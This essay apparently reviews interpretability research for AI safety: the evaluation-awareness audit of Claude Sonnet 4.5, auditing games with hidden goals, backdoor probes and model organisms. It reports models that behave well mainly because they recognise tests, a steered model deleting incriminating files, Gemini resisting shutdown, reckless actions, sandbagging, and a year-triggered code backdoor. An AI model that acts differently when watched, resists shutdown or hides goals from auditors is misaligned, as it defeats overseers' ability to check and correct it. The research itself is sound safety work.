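Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. If a model behaves well for this reason, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. Discarding every answer that mentions a test may not solve the problem, because the model might also recognise tests without mentioning them.

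Anthropic first examined what had changed during the last phase of training. Using a sparse autoencoder, the team found that several features related to fakery had become more active on the test scenarios. These included features for suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. For the 100 scenarios, the team measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about testing could not explain the increase.

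A simpler technique, which used only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens, pointed the same way:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Here the new score comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the old one from Claude Sonnet 4. Setting α to 1 doubles every difference between the two models. The amplified model mentioned testing more often, including in one scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it.

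To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the team used steering vectors. It made one of them by subtracting the model's activations at the end of two short sentences:

*v* = *a*("The following is a fictional scenario.") − *a*("The following is a real scenario.")

The sentences are nearly identical, so most of what they share should cancel, leaving a direction that represents fiction as opposed to reality. The team then subtracted a multiple of *v* from the model's activations at every token while the model worked through a scenario. The team tried 14 vectors in all, four from pairs of prompts like this one and ten from features of the sparse autoencoder.

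All 14 made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been sharing trade secrets with students, and it learns that a compliance check is coming. It normally refused to delete the incriminating files, but it deleted them when the team subtracted a vector for being tested. The refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unstated awareness of being tested may have influenced it.

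The effect was much weaker on two other tests.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | about 11% | 0% | over 80% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | over 40% | 0% | 100% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | – | 0% | 10% | 0% |

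The table doesn't support the Google DeepMind team's broad conclusion that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. On research sabotage, steering brought back only a small part of the older model's misbehaviour. The largest effect came from the 100 scenarios, which closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of test. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part of the model's improvement, and found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers. Recognising a test may simply have reminded the model of its principles.

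### Did steering reveal the misbehaviour or cause it?

Steering can teach researchers about a model, but it can also impair the model. Anthropic's team chose the strength of each intervention by hand and discarded garbled answers, but a model can become careless at strengths too low to garble its answers. In the example with the deleted files, the steered model didn't reason about whether deleting them was right, and the team acknowledged that steering might simply have made its reasoning worse.

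As a control, the team steered the model with ten randomly chosen features and saw no misbehaviour, so a strong disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The team matched the strength of these random features to that of the other features, but not to that of the vectors from pairs of prompts, which varied in strength. The control is therefore less informative about those vectors.

A vector might also represent something besides what its label names. If the direction for fiction overlapped with one for ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if the model had never recognised the test. Anthropic considered this unlikely because the prompts didn't mention right or wrong, but could not rule it out. The evidence from the model's behaviour without any vectors subtracted is weak. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, the four main features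 predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test.

The 8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. It would be too low if steering removed only some of the awareness, and too high if steering also weakened the model's principles. With 100 scenarios, a result of 8% or 9% is compatible with an underlying rate between about 4% and 16%. The 8% figure is also the highest result from 14 vectors, so it probably overstates even the effect of the vector that produced it.

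Even so, the case is one of the best examples of internal methods helping with safety. The problem arose in a commercial model, and researchers had not picked it for being easy. Behavioural tests had given a reassuring result, and examining the model's internals gave Anthropic a reason to trust that result less.

This result is much weaker evidence for the detailed case studies that the streetlight critique targets. The team did not trace a circuit, and wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect. Google DeepMind's researchers report that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. Neel Nanda, who leads that team, makes much the same point more bluntly in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

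Anthropic's results are slightly more favourable to sparse autoencoders. In longer simulated conversations, where another model tried to draw out bad behaviour, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of it. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content. The autoencoder had also helped the team notice that awareness was growing, although the model's own remarks already strongly suggested this.

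Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers were the right people for this project because they had learned to work with model internals. This suggests the older case studies had some value as training. Still, someone could learn to subtract one set of activations from another without spending months studying a circuit.

Anthropic compared its vectors with each other and with random features, but its account of the audit reports no comparison with a method that doesn't alter the model's internals. Obvious alternatives are making the scenarios more realistic or telling the model that they are real. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that realistic tests are hard to write, partly because models can recognise text written by AI, and they can't think of a method they would expect to beat steering. They may well be right, but finding out would require running the comparison.

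### Later audits

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic later searched the activations of Claude Mythos for unspoken evaluation awareness, then suppressed it to see whether behaviour changed. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this required finding a representation of the awareness but not explaining the circuit that produces it.

Anthropic used interpretability to study the reckless or destructive actions that Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, sometimes takes to achieve a user's goals. The analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as wrong while carrying them out. This could matter a great deal, because a model that doesn't recognise a boundary needs different training from one that recognises it and crosses it anyway. Judging how much the internal analysis added would require knowing how often the model's written reasoning already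 made this clear. Anthropic's summary of the finding includes neither that comparison nor the name of the technique used.

These methods have helped Anthropic measure evaluation awareness but have not eliminated it. Anthropic reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more frequent in Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, than in earlier models.

Google DeepMind's most instructive example did not require examining the model's internals. In tests, Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The team began by reading the model's written reasoning and found that Gemini was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

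If Google DeepMind's team had started by searching for a self-preservation circuit, they might have spent months on a problem that one sentence could fix. But other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted even with the same fix. The team could not look inside those models to find out why.

### An assumption that few have tested

In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is "in fact largely untested". They ask whether each method helps with tasks such as detecting deception, and whether people could do those tasks just as well without it.

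The clearest success they describe comes from a simple probe. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a probe could detect the trigger from the model's activations, ranking a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probe did not remove the behaviour either, and the behaviour may have been unusually easy to detect because researchers had planted it, as they had Casper's trojans.

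Researchers have also had some success using features to remove dangerous knowledge from models. A method called PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for a dangerous subject, then edits the weights that produce them. It reduced accuracy on the chosen subjects almost to chance and damaged other knowledge less than the methods it was compared with. This is close to what Casper asked for in 2024, although Barez and colleagues warn that some prompts may still bring out knowledge that such a method was supposed to erase.

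Removing dangerous material from the training data is an alternative to PISCES that doesn't require looking inside the model. Models trained this way resisted relearning about biological threats through 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. Filtering is expensive because developers have to train the model again, so editing a trained model would be valuable if it proved equally durable.

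The evidence for steering as a safeguard is weaker. Steering vectors can make a model less sycophantic, but they often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the ones used to create them. Barez and colleagues also note that instructing the model often works better than methods that change its internals.

For circuits, they mostly describe what might be possible. In their example, a second model would monitor a circuit as it forms while the first model generates text, and stop it if features for explosives began to influence the next word. This is a potential design, and they report no trial of it. The tools would also require a lot of computation, since training one kind of replacement model for a 9-billion-parameter language model can take thousands of GPU hours.

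Barez and colleagues also worry that a partial explanation could make people overconfident. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third found in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete. If careful work on small networks needs two rounds of correction, a developer shouldn't release a model just because one analysis found no sign of deception. The review recommends that researchers state exactly which parts of a model they examined and combine their results with behavioural tests.

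Barez and colleagues say few people have tested this assumption, though it may still be true. They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, a reasonable forecast that rests partly on the same assumption. They also advise anyone planning a large investment in interpretability to estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money. For the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this would mean estimating how much Anthropic could have learned by putting the same effort into more realistic tests.

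## Does choosing tasks for their bearing on safety answer the critique?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems for their importance to making AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most things) go well. A team that wants measurable progress will still prefer problems it can measure, so choosing problems this way may not fully answer the streetlight critique.

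The team recommends roughly this procedure:

1. Choose a goal that matters for future AI, which the team calls a North Star.
2. Choose a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Success on it should change the researchers' minds about how close the goal is.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. Invent a new method only if these fail.
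4. If there is no obvious proxy task, explore freely for a fixed time, ideally two weeks, and then look for one. Extend the time at most once.

One project started from the worry that a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to rely on them. Developers may not be able to remove every hint. The researchers therefore trained models on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and looked for a way to stop the models from learning it that didn't involve changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

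In another project, which began with curiosity, two researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing before it answers, with the model it was built from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The original model could continue fairly well from "Wait" but was bad at producing it at the right points. To test this, the researchers generated the text with the original model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

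The team says it changed direction mainly because models now do things worth studying for safety, such as recognising tests, and because progress towards complete reverse-engineering has been disappointing. It treats the pursuit of full understanding, which Gao defends, as one bet among several. It also thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years and particularly values work that would be useful by then.

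It no longer includes toy models or GPT-2 small among the settings where following curiosity is likely to be useful, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Casper made much the same complaint in 2023.

### What reconstruction error didn't show

The team blames its slow start with sparse autoencoders on a lack of proxy tasks. One of its reconstruction scores measured how much worse a model's predictions get when the autoencoder's approximate activations replace the real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one autoencoder raises the model's average prediction error from 2.0 to 2.2, and a better one raises it only to 2.1. This improvement doesn't show whether the better autoencoder can find a hidden goal, or how low the error would have to be for it to do so.

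Practical tasks gave clearer answers. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but the prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has any information about a person it is asked about. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says autoencoders work well when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

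The choice of proxy task can therefore decide which method performs best. Tasks are easiest to score when everyone knows the concept in advance, and those tasks favour probes and steering vectors. An auditor looking for unknown flaws in a new model doesn't know in advance which concepts to look for, so a good proxy for auditing has to hide the answer from the people being tested.

### The auditing game

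In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a task of this kind. They gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate the model. It was a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known problem. It exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic also studied it with attribution graphs.

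Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the recipe on an open model, using a simpler training method for the second and third stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about some 50 flaws in reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these flaws, but held five back.
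3. They trained it to hide its goal under questioning.

The finished model also exploited the five flaws held back in the second stage. Its training data described them, but it had not been trained to act on them. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four original teams found the goal. Google DeepMind's team admires the game but points out that auditors received a dataset containing a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". In a real model, the data responsible for a hidden goal might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular data to find.

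Anthropic made the game harder in May 2026 by giving a similar model to an AI auditor that could not see the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier interpretability tools had succeeded by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to that data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present the new tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

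The auditor found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. If attempts were independent, an auditor with a 12% success rate would have about a 92% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. But it would also give about 18 wrong answers, and in a real audit nobody would know which ones were wrong. Anthropic trained the tool on reconstruction, the kind of measure from which Google DeepMind's team had learned so little, but the game gave a much better idea of what the tool could do.

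AuditBench, a broader successor, contains 56 models, with 14 hidden behaviours each trained in four ways. For example, some models secretly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others try to make users emotionally attached to them. An AI investigator could chat with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

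With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write the openings of many texts, and the suspect model then continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

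In one of the better cases for sparse autoencoders, they helped the investigator notice a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone. Two tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs helped the investigator notice it in 15 of 16.

Auditors lost one such game, according to Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers involved. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had trained some models to underperform on tests and mixed them with decoys that had no such training.

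### Is a planted goal easier to find?

These games are useful only if a planted goal resembles one that could arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason to doubt this. They gave 10,000 unrelated web texts to a model organism and to the model it came from, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

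*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after training − *h*ⱼ before training)

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*. One model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes. Adding this difference to its activations made it write about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Training on one narrow subject had apparently given the model a slight, constant bias toward that subject.

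An AI agent that had this information identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even with 50 chances to question the models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues could remove most of the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data, though some models then learned the intended false facts less well.

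Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, got less consistent results from mixing in unrelated data. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. Within each family of models, they tried to match how often the quirk appeared, so that a tool would not do better just because one model showed the quirk more. In eight comparisons using one tool, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

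How a model acquired its quirk mattered much more. With the same tool, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also usually among the hardest to find when the researchers blended them into the model's original training data, which is more realistic. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the same may not hold for a subtle goal in a much larger model.

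Unrealistic training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of the submarine study's models with a tool that translates activations into likely words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In another collection of models, training had damaged some so badly that they answered "yes" or "no" and could not explain why. An auditor who failed on such a model might do better on an undamaged one.

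We therefore can't estimate a tool's success rate on real hidden goals by taking its score on model organisms and subtracting a fixed amount for the added difficulty. The bias depends on the tool and the training recipe, and researchers have no collection of naturally arising hidden goals for comparison. Testing each tool on several kinds of model organism, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, would at least show which results depend on one recipe.

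### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Even a well-chosen proxy can become misleading once people optimize heavily for it. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose a benchmark has 100 lies, and 90 of them come with an admission in the model's reasoning. This detector scores 90%, while a second detector that catches 70% of lies, with or without an admission, scores 70%. If only 5% of lies in real use come with an admission, the first detector catches 5% of them and the second still catches 70%.

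The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from the goal, to test their methods on different data, and to replace a proxy that has stopped working. It also wants evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For instance, showing that a vector changes how often a model attempts blackmail is more convincing than showing that a feature seems to represent being tested.

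These are sensible habits, but the team gives no rule for recognising when a proxy has failed. To check the lie detector, researchers would need examples of unadmitted lies, which are hard to collect because nobody has confirmed that they are lies. The auditing game was easier to correct because Anthropic could remove the training documents once people saw that tools were succeeding by finding them.

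A critic argued in 2026 that judging research this way would crowd out understanding. Interpretability can teach researchers something about a model or improve a score, and it often does one without the other. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources. If interpretability has to compete on scores with methods that don't need those resources, the critic expects the surviving projects to be the ones that outscore those methods, whether or not they explain anything. The critic's example is Anthropic's tool for describing activations. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the description may include thoughts that never occurred in the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and tries to confirm what it finds by other means.

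The critic is right about the incentive, but Google DeepMind's proposal is less strict than this criticism suggests. It requires a project that aims to understand something important for safety to make a prediction that could turn out false, but not to beat other methods. The claim that one direction controls refusal, for example, makes such a prediction.

Google DeepMind's team gives the objection better support in its account of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which it considers unusually successful at exploratory work. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. In one of Lindsey's projects, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. The DeepMind team concedes that looking for a proxy task from the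 start might have led nowhere. It attributes the group's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before they had the theories. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They expect plenty of it to happen anyway because researchers enjoy it.

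### Problems that nobody can measure yet

The team usually advises waiting for more capable models when the best available proxies are very poor. Its example is deception in a model that reasons in vectors people can't read, instead of in words. The team calls this problem extremely important but doesn't know what such models will look like. It also thinks researchers could reasonably put off work on lie detectors until they have better examples of models deceiving people without having been trained to.

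This is good advice for one team with other useful things to do. But if everyone followed it, no one would study the problems until suitable models existed, and those might be the first models able to deceive people effectively. In that case, researchers would have little time to develop a method. The advice assumes that good proxies will appear some time before the danger does.

Some critics extend the streetlight critique to AI safety research in general, arguing that well-funded work with clear feedback and established methods inevitably ends up on the easier problems. Even if those problems build useful skills, they argue, researchers are not working on the hard ones in the meantime, and there may be no series of measurable steps from one to the other. These critics would rather move funding to talented newcomers who want to work independently on the central problems, mostly through theory.

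One reply in the same debate was that a subject may be hard to study only because so few people have tried. The replier guessed that between 100 and 1,000 people worldwide work on interpretability full time. The auditing game is a modest example of researchers making a subject easier to study, since it let them practise finding hidden goals before they had confirmed natural cases. The critics' alternative also has a weakness, because without feedback it is hard to tell whether a theory of the central difficulties is making progress.

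Choosing tasks for their bearing on safety is a good answer to the complaint that interpretability explains behaviours that don't matter. An imperfect test for hidden goals is much closer to what concerns safety researchers than a circuit for completing a sentence about Mary and John. This approach also makes it easier to notice when methods fail to carry over, because the team works on current models and compares its methods with simpler ones.

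Choosing tasks for their bearing on safety does much less to address the problem of unrepresentative cases. Google DeepMind's team thinks that networks have some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messier rules, that the field's successes came from the readable part, and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to leave the rest unexplained. A behaviour also has to be measurable before it can become a proxy task, so the tasks are still a selected group.

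In one of the team's projects, the researchers relied less on choosing a behaviour in advance. They read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for anything strange, and found some awareness of being tested and signs of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". A project like this can show which odd behaviours occur in a leading model, though researchers would still have to find out how many they could explain.
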